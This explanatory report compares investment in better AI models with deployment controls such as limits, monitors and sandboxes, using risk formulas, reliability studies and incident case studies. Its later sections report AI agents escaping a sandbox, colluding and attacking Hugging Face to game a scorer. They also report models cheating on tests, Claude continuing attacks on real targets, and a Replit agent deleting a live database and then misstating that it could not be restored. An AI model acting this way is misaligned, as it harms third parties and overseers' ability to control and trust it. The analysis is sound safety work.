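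Rollback works less well outside a computer's own files. An agent can't unsend an email, and a customer may already have spent a refund. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* warns that an agent restored to an earlier state may repeat a payment it has already made, so the payment system needs its own record of completed transactions. Recovery is even harder when agents from different organisations interact. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that failures can then arise that no single organisation's controls can reach.

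### Why slow responses waste good detection

In Srivastava's formula, monitoring multiplies q by 1 − d·t·c, where d is the chance of detecting a failure, t is the chance of responding in time, and c is the chance of containing it.

Suppose a monitor detects 90% of failures, staff respond in time to half of those, and a timely response works 90% of the time. Monitoring then prevents about 40% of the harm (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.405). Perfect detection would raise this to 45%, while responding in time to 90% of detected failures would raise it to 73%.

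The fully automated bank in the earlier example loses $1,275,000 a month. Perfect detection would save a further $57,000 a month, while the faster response would save a further $413,000. Such a bank should spend its next dollar on responding faster, perhaps by letting the monitor freeze a loan automatically, unless that costs far more than improving detection.

Besides treating contained failures as harmless and missed ones as no more or less dangerous than before, the formula makes three assumptions:

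- Monitoring changes neither how often failures happen nor how severe the resulting harm is.
- The three probabilities come from the same failures and operating conditions as q, and the system had no detection or containment before.
- Containment happens before the harm.

The last assumption is false whenever harm is immediate. If an agent emails medical records to a stranger, an alarm ten seconds later cannot prevent the disclosure.

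Small uncertainties about the three steps also combine into a larger uncertainty about the share of failures contained. In one of Srivastava's hypothetical cases, d lies between 70% and 90%, while t and c each lie between 60% and 80%. The share contained could then be anywhere from 25% to 58%.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* provides some evidence about how detection and response work in practice, from 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, mostly on research questions. The typical error entered 18% of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the final failure, but the agents rarely acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, yet no response fully removed the error. Often the agents changed their next step but kept the false assumption behind it.

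These numbers can't be used as estimates of d, t and c, because the study looked only at runs that failed. If agents caught an error and recovered, the run would not be in the sample. The study is more useful for showing which controls might have helped:

| Control | Share of failed runs it might have reached |
|---|---|
| A separate model that reads the evidence the agent ignored | 74% |
| Task requirements and limits fixed at the start | 67% |
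| Checking assumptions against the actual system before acting | 43% |
| A rule that halts a stalled run | 40% |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |
| Rules on which actions are allowed | 32% |

Restoring an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in the plan or the instructions, so the agent would have repeated it.

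Claude made these judgements from the records, and no one reran the tasks with the controls in place. In nearly all the runs, the agents also had no effect on any shared or outside system. The table therefore provides little evidence of how well permissions and spending limits prevent real damage.

A circuit breaker halts a stalled run automatically when activity crosses a set threshold. It could have ended the wait for Alex Turner after five turns instead of 81. It would not have restored the account's name, and it would not stop an agent that makes steady progress towards a wrong answer. Stopping can also leave work half finished, and a threshold set too low will interrupt long tasks that would have succeeded.

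### When two controls fail together

Every control misses some failures, so a deployer may want two. If the first misses 10% of failures, the second misses 20%, and they fail independently, then 2% of failures (10% × 20%) get past both.

If one control misses 10% of failures and a second misses 20%, the share that gets past both could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. It is 0% if the second control catches everything the first misses. It is 10% if the second control misses all of those failures too, in which case it adds nothing. The share can't exceed 10% because the first control stops the other 90% by itself.

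For the same bank, the first control alone would reduce the monthly loss from $1,275,000 to $127,500, if the failures it misses are as likely to do harm and as costly as before. The second control would save a further $102,000 if the two fail independently, but it could save nothing if they fail together. A bank that multiplies the two rates without checking for this might pay $80,000 a month for a second control that prevents no further losses.

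Controls are more likely to fail together if they share code, data, suppliers or login credentials. Two classifiers built on the same language model may miss the same unusual request, and a server crash can disable both the spending limit and the alarm that reports on it. A limit on the payment server and a model that reads the agent's messages share less, so they are probably a better pair. Srivastava recommends treating any two controls as possibly linked until a test with both impaired shows otherwise.

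### What 60 clean tests prove

In Srivastava's invented example, the shop's server rejected all 60 forced over-limit refunds. A control that fails now and then could easily pass this test:

| True failure rate of the control | Chance of passing all 60 tests |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% |
| 1% | 55% |
| 2% | 30% |
| 5% | 5% |

The test barely distinguishes a control that fails once in 100 attempts from one that never fails. If the failure rate is 1% and the agent makes 100 over-limit requests in a year, the server has a 63% chance of paying at least one of them.

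To be 95% confident that an attack succeeds less than 10% of the time, testers need 29 tests in which it always fails. They need 299 for a rate below 1%, and about ten times as many for each further tenfold reduction. Published tests can be much smaller. In one experiment, Peters-Gill and colleagues ran a known attack five times against agents protected by CaMeL, and it failed every time. That result alone is compatible with a success rate of up to about 45%. Their stronger evidence is CaMeL's design, which prevents untrusted text from changing the protected agent's plan.

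The calculation also assumes that each test is independent and resembles real use. Sixty versions of the same request may amount to little more than one test, and an attacker will look for the case that the shop didn't try. For a simple control, the shop should therefore also have an engineer inspect the design. The engineer can read the few lines of code that compare a refund with the limit and check that no other route leads to the payment system. Nobody can inspect a classifier in this way, so its safety case depends much more on testing.

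Test results also go out of date. Srivastava proposes recording which parts of the system each result depends on, so that a change triggers only the relevant tests. A new version of the model might require retesting the classifier, while a limit that works the same way whatever the model writes should need less retesting. A deployer that updates its model every few months should include the cost of these repeated tests in the cost of a control.

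## What is the case for putting the money into better models?

When a developer fixes a fault in its model, every customer benefits, whereas each customer usually has to set up its own controls. This is probably the best argument for spending on models. Other arguments are that people can't catch some failures in time, they can't undo some kinds of harm, controls slow down the work, and monitoring may get harder as models become more capable. Several of these arguments favour a particular kind of control instead.

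### One fix for every customer

Suppose 2,000 shops use the same model to handle refunds, and it often misreads clauses about sale items. The developer could fix this for $1 million, while having each shop run its own check for the error would cost $5,000 per shop, or $10 million in total. The developer's fix would prevent more harm per dollar even if it prevented only a fifth as much harm as the checks.

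Switching to a newer model might lower both a shop's failure rate and its bill. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI charges 20% less per unit of text for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra, even though the newer model scored higher in OpenAI's own tests.

Companies can share some controls just as cheaply, though. A developer can run one classifier for all its customers, and a payment company can offer a refund limit as a setting. The argument for better models is strongest for errors that many deployers have in common and weakest for errors that depend on one shop's rules, which the developer has never seen.

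Deployers that share a model also share its faults. Nagaraj and Lee show that a shared model becomes a more attractive target as more agents depend on it, because a single attack reaches them all. In their illustrative example, an attacker who wants money prefers the shared model once about 36 agents use it, and one who mainly wants disruption prefers it at about 5. A bad update would also reach every customer at once, so each deployer needs some protection that doesn't depend on the model.

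### How quickly are failures falling?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks on their own:

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 30% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 25% |

Success on the shorter tasks doubled, but failures fell only from 77% to 54%. The best way to divide a budget depends on the percentage cut in p, so the last column is the relevant one. A cut of 25% to 30% in seven months is still large, especially for a deployer that gets it by upgrading.

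These numbers reflect both the models and the tasks they were given. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, relays OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. The models improved more than the table suggests if staff handed over harder tasks, and less if staff learned to avoid hopeless ones. Success rates ranged from 79% at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. An agent that fails to finish a task also hasn't necessarily done any harm.

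METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The 80% horizon is much shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (2025) reports METR's figures for GPT-5, a 2025 model, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%.

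Few shops would trust refunds to an agent that fails one time in five. A logistic (S-shaped) curve through GPT-5's two points puts its 99% horizon, the length of task it can complete 99% of the time, at about half a minute. This is a rough extrapolation, but it shows how quickly the tasks a model can handle get shorter as the required success rate rises.

The same curve also gives an optimistic forecast for model improvement. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling roughly every seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the more recent doubling time at about four months. If the curve kept its shape, each doubling would cut failures on easy tasks by about 43%, and a year at the faster pace would cut them by about 82%. The bank in the earlier example needs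 roughly that cut, from 3% to 0.53%, to match its reviewers. But it would have to wait about a year, and if it ran without review in the meantime, it would lose about $7.5 million on Srivastava and Sah's assumptions.

The length of tasks that models can complete with 80% success has grown quickly on METR's tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives an 80% horizon of about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an early 2026 model. That is nearly ten times the figure for GPT-5, although METR changed its set of tasks between the two measurements. METR put the same model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, which is still at least four times its 80% horizon.

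Naam's main point is that results on real work are very different from METR's. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks that take about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Some of the difference comes from how the tasks are timed, since an expert inside a company may finish a task up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers METR uses. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied, so an 82% annual cut in failures is probably too optimistic for most deployers.

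Models also seem to improve fastest where a computer can check the answer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newest results, which cover longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models designed tests for other AI systems, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. A refund agent might therefore improve at applying a written deadline sooner than at judging whether a customer's excuse is credible.

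On checkable tasks, progress may be speeding up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast and warned that its index might exaggerate real improvement. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

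### Average accuracy and repeated runs

An agent that completes a task once may fail when it tries again, so *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) separates an agent's average success rate from the share of tasks it completes on every attempt.

Suppose two agents each succeed 90% of the time, and each tries every task five times. One always fails on the same tenth of the tasks, so it completes 90% of them on all five attempts. The other has a 10% chance of failing on each attempt, so it completes only 59% on all five. A deployer could use a short test to find the tasks the first agent fails and give them to staff, but the second agent might fail on any task.

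OpenAI recently reported that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK. Its average accuracy could have been from 62.5% to 92.5%, depending on how often it got the other questions right.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from early 2024 to mid-2026. The models attempted 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, five times each. Accuracy rose substantially over the period, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Consistency between attempts stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rewording a request without changing its meaning also affected many models' results.

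This is weaker evidence against model improvement than it seems, because an agent that fails a task on all five attempts gets a perfect consistency score. If a better model succeeds on four of the five, its score drops from 1 to 0.36, even though it fails 80% less often. Low consistency makes failures harder to predict, but it doesn't show that p has stayed the same.

Rabanser and colleagues also counted rule violations in the customer-service tasks, such as changing a booking without authorisation or skipping an identity check. Recent models broke the rules much less often, and the most capable model from each company did best. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Another model judged what counted as a violation, and 26 tasks are too few to reveal rare problems. Still, the results are fairly good evidence that developers can reduce the failures that matter to a deployer.

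### One million actions

An agent that fails on 0.01% of its actions will fail about 100 times in a million actions. If 85% of those failures lead to harm, as Srivastava and Sah assume for the bank without reviewers, about 85 will be harmful. A model with half the failure rate would fail about 50 times. But if the deployer gives it ten times as much work because of its success, it will fail about 500 times.

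A large number of actions doesn't by itself favour controls, because halving p or halving q would prevent the same number of harmful failures. If each failure costs $50, the total loss is only about $4,250, and either improvement may be worth little.

The number of actions matters more when even one failure is unacceptable. To have a 95% chance of no failures in a million actions, the agent must fail less than about once in 20 million actions. To demonstrate this with 95% confidence, the developer would need nearly 60 million test actions without a failure. Rabanser and colleagues point out that the strictest level of one industrial safety standard requires a dangerous-failure probability below one in 100,000, which is a tenth of 0.01%. Engineers generally reach such rates with backups and automatic shutdowns as well as better components.

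Rare failures are also hard to train away. If an agent fails once in 10,000 actions, its developer needs about a million actions to collect 100 examples, and these may have many different causes. The developer can write artificial examples, but only of failures it has thought of. A deployment control such as a daily cap on refunds limits the loss whatever the cause of the failure.

However, human review becomes expensive at this volume. Spending 16 seconds on each of a million actions would take staff about 4,400 hours and cost about $133,000 at $30 an hour. If they caught 45% of the failures, as reviewers given short descriptions did in one experiment, the review would cost about $3,000 for each failure stopped. A limit on a payment server costs roughly the same to build whether it handles a thousand requests or a million, and the same is true of a correction to the model. When actions are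 numerous and failures are rare, a deployer should usually compare better models with automatic limits, and keep its reviewers for the few decisions that justify the cost.

### Errors that nobody recognises in time

A monitor can't stop a failure that looks like a success. A loan to someone who will default may seem sensible for two years, and a $50 refund to the wrong customer looks like any other refund.

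In 28% of the 95 failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the record contained no evidence against the error before the failure, so a monitor that read only the record would have had little basis for detecting it. The median gap between the error and its first visible symptom was about two-thirds of the run.

Better training could prevent some of these hidden errors, but a developer also needs a way to recognise them. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, has worked best in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. If nobody can tell a good decision from a bad one, the developer doesn't know which to reward.

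The case for spending on better models is therefore strongest when people recognise a failure late. By the time a borrower defaults, no control can stop the bank from paying out the loan, but the developer can use the default to train the next model. If people never recognise the failure, neither monitoring nor ordinary training will help much. The bank can still cap the size of each loan, which limits its losses even if nobody knows which loans are bad.

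### Irreversible harm and the zero detection budget

Irreversible harm seems to favour spending on the model, because any response would come too late to contain it. A theorem by Nagaraj and Lee might appear to confirm this. It shows that a defender dividing a fixed budget between detection and prevention should spend nothing on detection if the attacker is capable enough.

But Nagaraj and Lee use "prevention" here, as in their argument about irreversible losses, to mean deployment controls that take a dangerous ability away from the agent, such as a hard limit on its trades. The theorem compares two kinds of control and does not include spending on model improvement.

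If the defender has a budget B and spends D of it on detection, the total risk in their model is:

**risk = b × e^(−D) + λ × (1 + δD) × e^(−2(B − D))**

The first term is reversible harm, which starts at b and falls as the defender spends more on detection. The second is irreversible harm, which rises with the attacker's capability, λ. The exponent contains a 2 because prevention reduces this harm in two ways: it makes an attack less likely to work and less worth attempting. δ measures how strongly detection pushes the attacker towards methods that monitors can't see.

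The best detection budget is zero whenever:

**λ ≥ b × e^(2B) ÷ (2 + δ)**

If B, b and δ all equal 1, the threshold is about 2.46. The defender should spend about a quarter of the budget on detection against an attacker with a capability of 1, but nothing against one with a capability of 3.7. In the second case, moving half the budget to detection would raise the risk from 1.50 to 2.65.

The theorem depends on the strong assumptions that the attacker is rational, knows the defences and has a fixed amount of effort to divide between methods, and that monitors can neither see nor stop the irreversible attack. The curves and parameters are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that nobody has measured the attacker's capability.

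The threshold depends heavily on the assumed curves. Even if detection never changed the attacker's behaviour (δ = 0), the threshold would only rise from 2.46 to 3.69. Doubling the budget B from 1 to 2 raises it to about 18, so a better-funded defender should keep some detection even against a much stronger attacker.

In another of their examples, heavy spending on detection raises the share of the attacker's effort that goes into undetectable methods from 14% to 99.8%, and harm from those methods rises from 0.15 to 0.40. But by the same equations, total harm falls from about 1.08 to 0.40, so detection is still useful unless irreversible harm is much worse than other harm. Monitoring also doesn't push accidental failures, such as misreading a refund policy, into forms that are harder to detect.

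A better model can still reduce irreversible harm, for instance by more often resisting instructions planted by an attacker. But an agent with no payment credentials and no other way to reach the payment system can't send an irrevocable payment, even when it follows those instructions.

### The cost of slowing the work

Organisations buy automation to save time, and a thorough review can use up most of the time saved. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher every day, according to the same Russian report. A researcher who spent eight hours a day on review would have only about ten minutes for each hour of the agents' work. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount.

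Automatic checks cause delays too. At the error rates in Anthropic's early tests, the Claude Code classifier would stop 83 of the 100 failures in a million actions and block about 4,000 legitimate actions, or 48 for each failure stopped. A more accurate model would avoid failures without these interruptions, although training can also make a model refuse reasonable requests.

The deployer can reduce the delay by choosing which work needs review. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) studies rules for deciding when an AI system's output can go out without expert review. It shows that, with enough expert evaluations before deployment, a deployer can find the rule that automates the most work while meeting its quality requirement. The method also limits the chance of approving an unsafe rule to a level the deployer chooses.

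This is useful for a deployer that rents its model, because it requires no change to the model that produces the work or the one that checks it. However, the guarantee covers only the rules the deployer considers. If none of them is safe enough, the deployer has to keep its experts, find another control or get a better model.

### Are more capable models harder to check?

Some controls depend on a person or another model understanding what the agent is doing. If more capable models are harder to understand, these controls could weaken just as agents take on more important work.

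Developers' own researchers have reported mixed findings on how well models can be monitored. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, who included staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, described the ability to read a model's written reasoning as valuable but fragile, because changes in training could remove it. Later that year, OpenAI researchers reported in *Monitoring Monitorability* that most leading models were fairly easy to monitor, and that longer written reasoning generally helped. They also found that a small model reasoning at length can be easier to monitor than a larger model of similar ability. Both papers predate the 2026 models, so neither settles the question for current systems.

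The monitor's own ability also matters. In an experiment described in METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), one model reviewed another's actions for signs of a second, unrelated task, and detection accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models. A deployer that upgrades its agent should therefore retest its monitor, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

Greater capability doesn't guarantee better behaviour either. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR notes that the wording of the test instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's account before publication.

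METR's estimate of what GPT-5.6 Sol could do depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. This is a problem for the argument that developers should spend more on models because monitoring is getting harder, since a developer also has to observe a model to find out whether training has made it fail less often. If the model hides its mistakes or behaves differently during tests, the developer may pay for an improvement that it can't confirm.

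A payment server can check a refund against a limit without anyone understanding the model. If monitoring becomes harder, that is therefore a better reason to rely on simple external limits than on training. Very capable agents may find ways around such limits, as OpenAI's agents did when they escaped their test environment in July 2026. A developer that can't trust a model's behaviour or contain the model can still hold back its release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

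## Which investment was missing when systems failed?

After a disaster, investigators can usually name a control that would have stopped it, and often a fault in the system too, so a single accident rarely shows which deserved more money. The best-documented cases are Knight Capital's trading losses in 2012, which Srivastava and Sah use as their main example, and several incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. In most of these cases a fairly cheap control was missing. They are much weaker evidence that the companies should have spent less on the system itself.

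### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The program that failed was an order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Programmers had written its rules by hand rather than training it on data, so the case is only an analogy for AI.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) explains what went wrong at Knight. Knight wrote new code for a new trading programme that opened on 1 August 2012. The code reused a switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the part of the code that counted completed trades, and it never checked whether Power Peg would still stop after filling an order.

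A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth. When the market opened, that server ran Power Peg and kept sending new orders for customer orders that Knight had already filled. In 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short another $3.15 billion.

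The SEC puts Knight's loss at over $460 million. Srivastava and Sah give $440 million, although they cite the same SEC order. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges (SEC press release, 2013).

Knight had several chances to limit the damage. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but nobody acted on them because Knight had not designed them as alerts. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the trading. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen that did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for disconnecting the router, so technicians tried to repair it while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which made those servers run Power Peg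 as well.

| Missing measure | What it would mainly have changed |
|---|---|
| Deleting Power Peg, or retesting it in 2005 | Fewer failures (p) |
| A second technician to check all eight servers | Fewer failures (p) |
| Treating the 97 emails as alerts | A lower chance of harm (q) |
| Comparing the orders sent with the orders received | A lower chance of harm (q), or a smaller loss (s) |
| A position limit that stops trading automatically | A smaller loss (s) |
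| Written instructions for disconnecting the router | A smaller loss (s) |

All of these seem cheap compared with a loss of $460 million. The SEC thought that a simple double-check of the servers could have prevented the event. Knight also knew how to build an automatic stop, because some of its trading strategies already shut down at a loss limit. It had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its desks traded on leftover test data, but it fixed only that desk's system.

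The SEC's investigators were looking for missing controls because the SEC was enforcing a rule that requires brokers to maintain risk controls. Its order is therefore not a neutral guide to what Knight lacked. Even so, some of the measures the investigators suggested would have kept the faulty code from running at all.

### Srivastava and Sah's two scenarios

Srivastava and Sah infer Knight's failure probability, p, from its actual loss of $440 million. They assume that q was 0.9 and that Knight could have lost at most about $500 million. Setting the expected loss equal to the actual loss gives a p of about 0.98 for each software release.

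This treats the loss from one very bad day as an average. A firm with a p of 0.98 would suffer a loss like this almost every time it updated its software. A firm whose releases fail once in 1,000 times could suffer the same loss, but its expected loss would be only $450,000 per release.

Slight changes to the inputs can also push p above 1, which is impossible for a probability. It would be 1.02 with the SEC's figure of $460 million, and 1.04 with a loss of $440 million and the q of 0.85 that Srivastava and Sah use for an equally automated bank.

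They then compare two ways in which Knight could have reduced its loss:

| Scenario | p | q | Expected loss | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened, on their estimates | 0.98 | 0.90 | $440 million | |
| More oversight | 0.98 | 0.15 | $74 million | 83% |
| More testing | 0.10 | 0.90 | $45 million | 90% |

Testing does better on these figures. But Srivastava and Sah assume the size of both improvements, and the only cost they mention is $1 million to $5 million a year for oversight, so the comparison can't show which was the better investment. They conclude that Knight should have moved substantial resources from model accuracy to deployment controls, but they also call p the dominant risk factor in this case.

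They support their conclusion by valuing eliminating q completely at $490 million (0.98 × $500 million). By the same method, eliminating p would have been worth almost as much, $450 million (0.9 × $500 million).

The value of oversight also depends heavily on the doubtful estimate of p. If p is 0.98, cutting q from 0.9 to 0.15 saves about $368 million per release. If p is one in 1,000, the same cut saves $375,000, and Knight would have needed between 3 and 14 releases a year to cover the cost of oversight. It probably made more. The loss also used up nearly all of Knight's capital, so it was worth paying more than the expected loss to avoid it. The oversight was therefore very likely worth buying, but the example doesn't show that it was worth more than testing.

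Another problem is that Srivastava and Sah include rollback and canary releases (a kind of staged release) in their testing scenario, although both are deployment controls. If they had counted these as oversight, controls might easily have come out ahead.

The oversight scenario has a similar flaw. It includes halting the system within five minutes, which Srivastava and Sah count as a reduction in q. Five minutes of bad trades would still have done harm, so the halt would mainly have reduced severity. If the loss had built up evenly, Knight would have lost about $51 million in those five minutes.

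Knight had used versions of both staged release and rollback. It installed the new code on a few servers at a time from 27 July, but the trading programme had not yet opened. A canary release only helps if the new software handles real work, so these stages probably couldn't have revealed the fault. On 1 August Knight removed the new code, which was a kind of rollback, but this spread the fault to more servers because the earlier version wasn't safe.

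### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic did involve learned models. They happened during tests in which the companies had switched off some of the safeguards they use for customers, to measure what the models could do. The incidents are therefore better evidence about how developers protect their own research than about how businesses deploy agents.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, out of tens of thousands, found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have attacked it mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. According to OpenAI's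 *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were trying to get around a check that the scorer did not perform.

The models were clearly part of the problem. OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. In one case, an agent broke into its test environment, copied the reference answer and received a high reward, which would have encouraged more cheating. During the attack, some agents wrote that they were probably exceeding their authority but continued anyway, while others refused to take part.

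The test also encouraged cheating. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Removing the impossible tasks, or rewarding agents for reporting them, might have prevented much of the trouble.

The containment was also weak, as the agents reached the internet through an internal service that supplied them with software and had its own connection. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It claims that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have checked this, since METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's own inquiry or its planned fixes. OpenAI also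 used its knowledge of the incident to improve how its monitors recognise this behaviour, so testing them on the same incident may overstate how well they work.

In any case, more monitoring might not have been enough, because OpenAI's staff had already noticed some of the behaviour. OpenAI sets out the sequence in its technical report:

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
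| Late May | An agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July response did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which they traced to a test | Decided that they did not need to stop the test |
| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator access to the software service | Took the service offline, fixed known weaknesses and restarted the tests on 7 July |
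| 19 July | Unusual use of internal accounts | Began stopping the tests, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended |

OpenAI detected a problem in June, two weeks before the break-in, but did not respond in time. The same weakness limits monitoring in Srivastava's formula. A clear rule about when to stop a test would have cost far less than a new monitoring system. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind a very serious alert unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

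OpenAI also repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT customers. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. The instructions work only if the model follows them, as with Summer Yue's instruction to her email agent, though the surrounding software may also restrict what the agent can do. OpenAI had already paid for this protection but had not used it in the original tests.

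### Anthropic's open network

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had asked Claude to attack fictional companies and had told it that it had no internet access. Claude did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside testing firm.

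| Model | Runs | Recognised that the target was real? | Stopped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Yes, in all four | No |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Considered it, then decided it was in a simulation | No |
| A newer research model | 1 | Yes, late in the run | Yes |

In the most serious case, Opus 4.7 reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data. Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real computers.

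Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This seems fair for the early part of each run, when Claude was doing what it was asked to do. With a closed network, the same actions would have been a correct attempt at the task. The open connection made them failures and also let them cause harm, so it raised both p and q.

The explanation is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept going after it had recognised that its target was real. Only the newest model stopped, so better training may have helped, but the three models faced different situations, and Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from the comparison. Checking that the network was closed would have been cheap and would have protected against all three models.

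Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so a closed network wasn't an option. This points more towards missing investment in the model than in deployment controls, although narrower access or closer monitoring might also have helped.

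### A deleted company database

Agents have also destroyed data in ordinary business use. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database, even though he had told it to make no changes without permission. The agent then told him he couldn't restore the data, which turned out to be wrong.

The agent disobeyed an instruction and gave false information, so a better model could have prevented the incident. But the agent could also delete a live database while helping to build software. In response, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. This control protects every customer who uses it, however the model behaves. The ability to restore an earlier version had already kept the loss small.

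### What the laboratories changed

What a company invests in after an accident gives some idea of what it thinks it was missing. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). It also moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

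OpenAI's plan for preventing another incident has four parts: stronger isolation, more monitoring, better alignment and faster incident response. Three of these are deployment controls, although that count doesn't show how OpenAI divided the money. The alignment work includes rewarding models for stopping when a task is impossible and teaching them to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources.

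Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August, according to OODA Loop. The company told Axios that it needed the time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that one new tool blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

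Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped work on new features. This is one of the few public figures for how a developer has shifted its effort towards protection. According to Gizmodo, the move began in early April, around the time Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model publicly because of cybersecurity concerns. It was not a response to the three incidents, which Anthropic didn't discover until July.

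These changes suggest that both companies thought their controls were too weak, which partly supports Srivastava and Sah. But companies may also choose controls after an accident because they are quicker to install. A developer can close a network connection in a day but may need months to train and test a better model.

The changes also don't show that the companies had been spending too much on alignment. Anthropic took its engineers from product work, and OpenAI increased both its alignment work and its security. Srivastava and Sah argue for moving money from model improvement to deployment controls, but these companies seem to have decided they needed more of both.

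The pauses were part of a response that OpenAI says has caused significant costs and delays to its research. A pause only prevents further failures while the company works to make its models less likely to fail and their failures less likely to cause harm. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the new, more secure environments first, which should have reduced the risk that the pause would also delay improvements to its models.

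### A model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), relays that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The reported fault was in the model's own behaviour, and no misconfigured network or ignored alert seems to have been involved.

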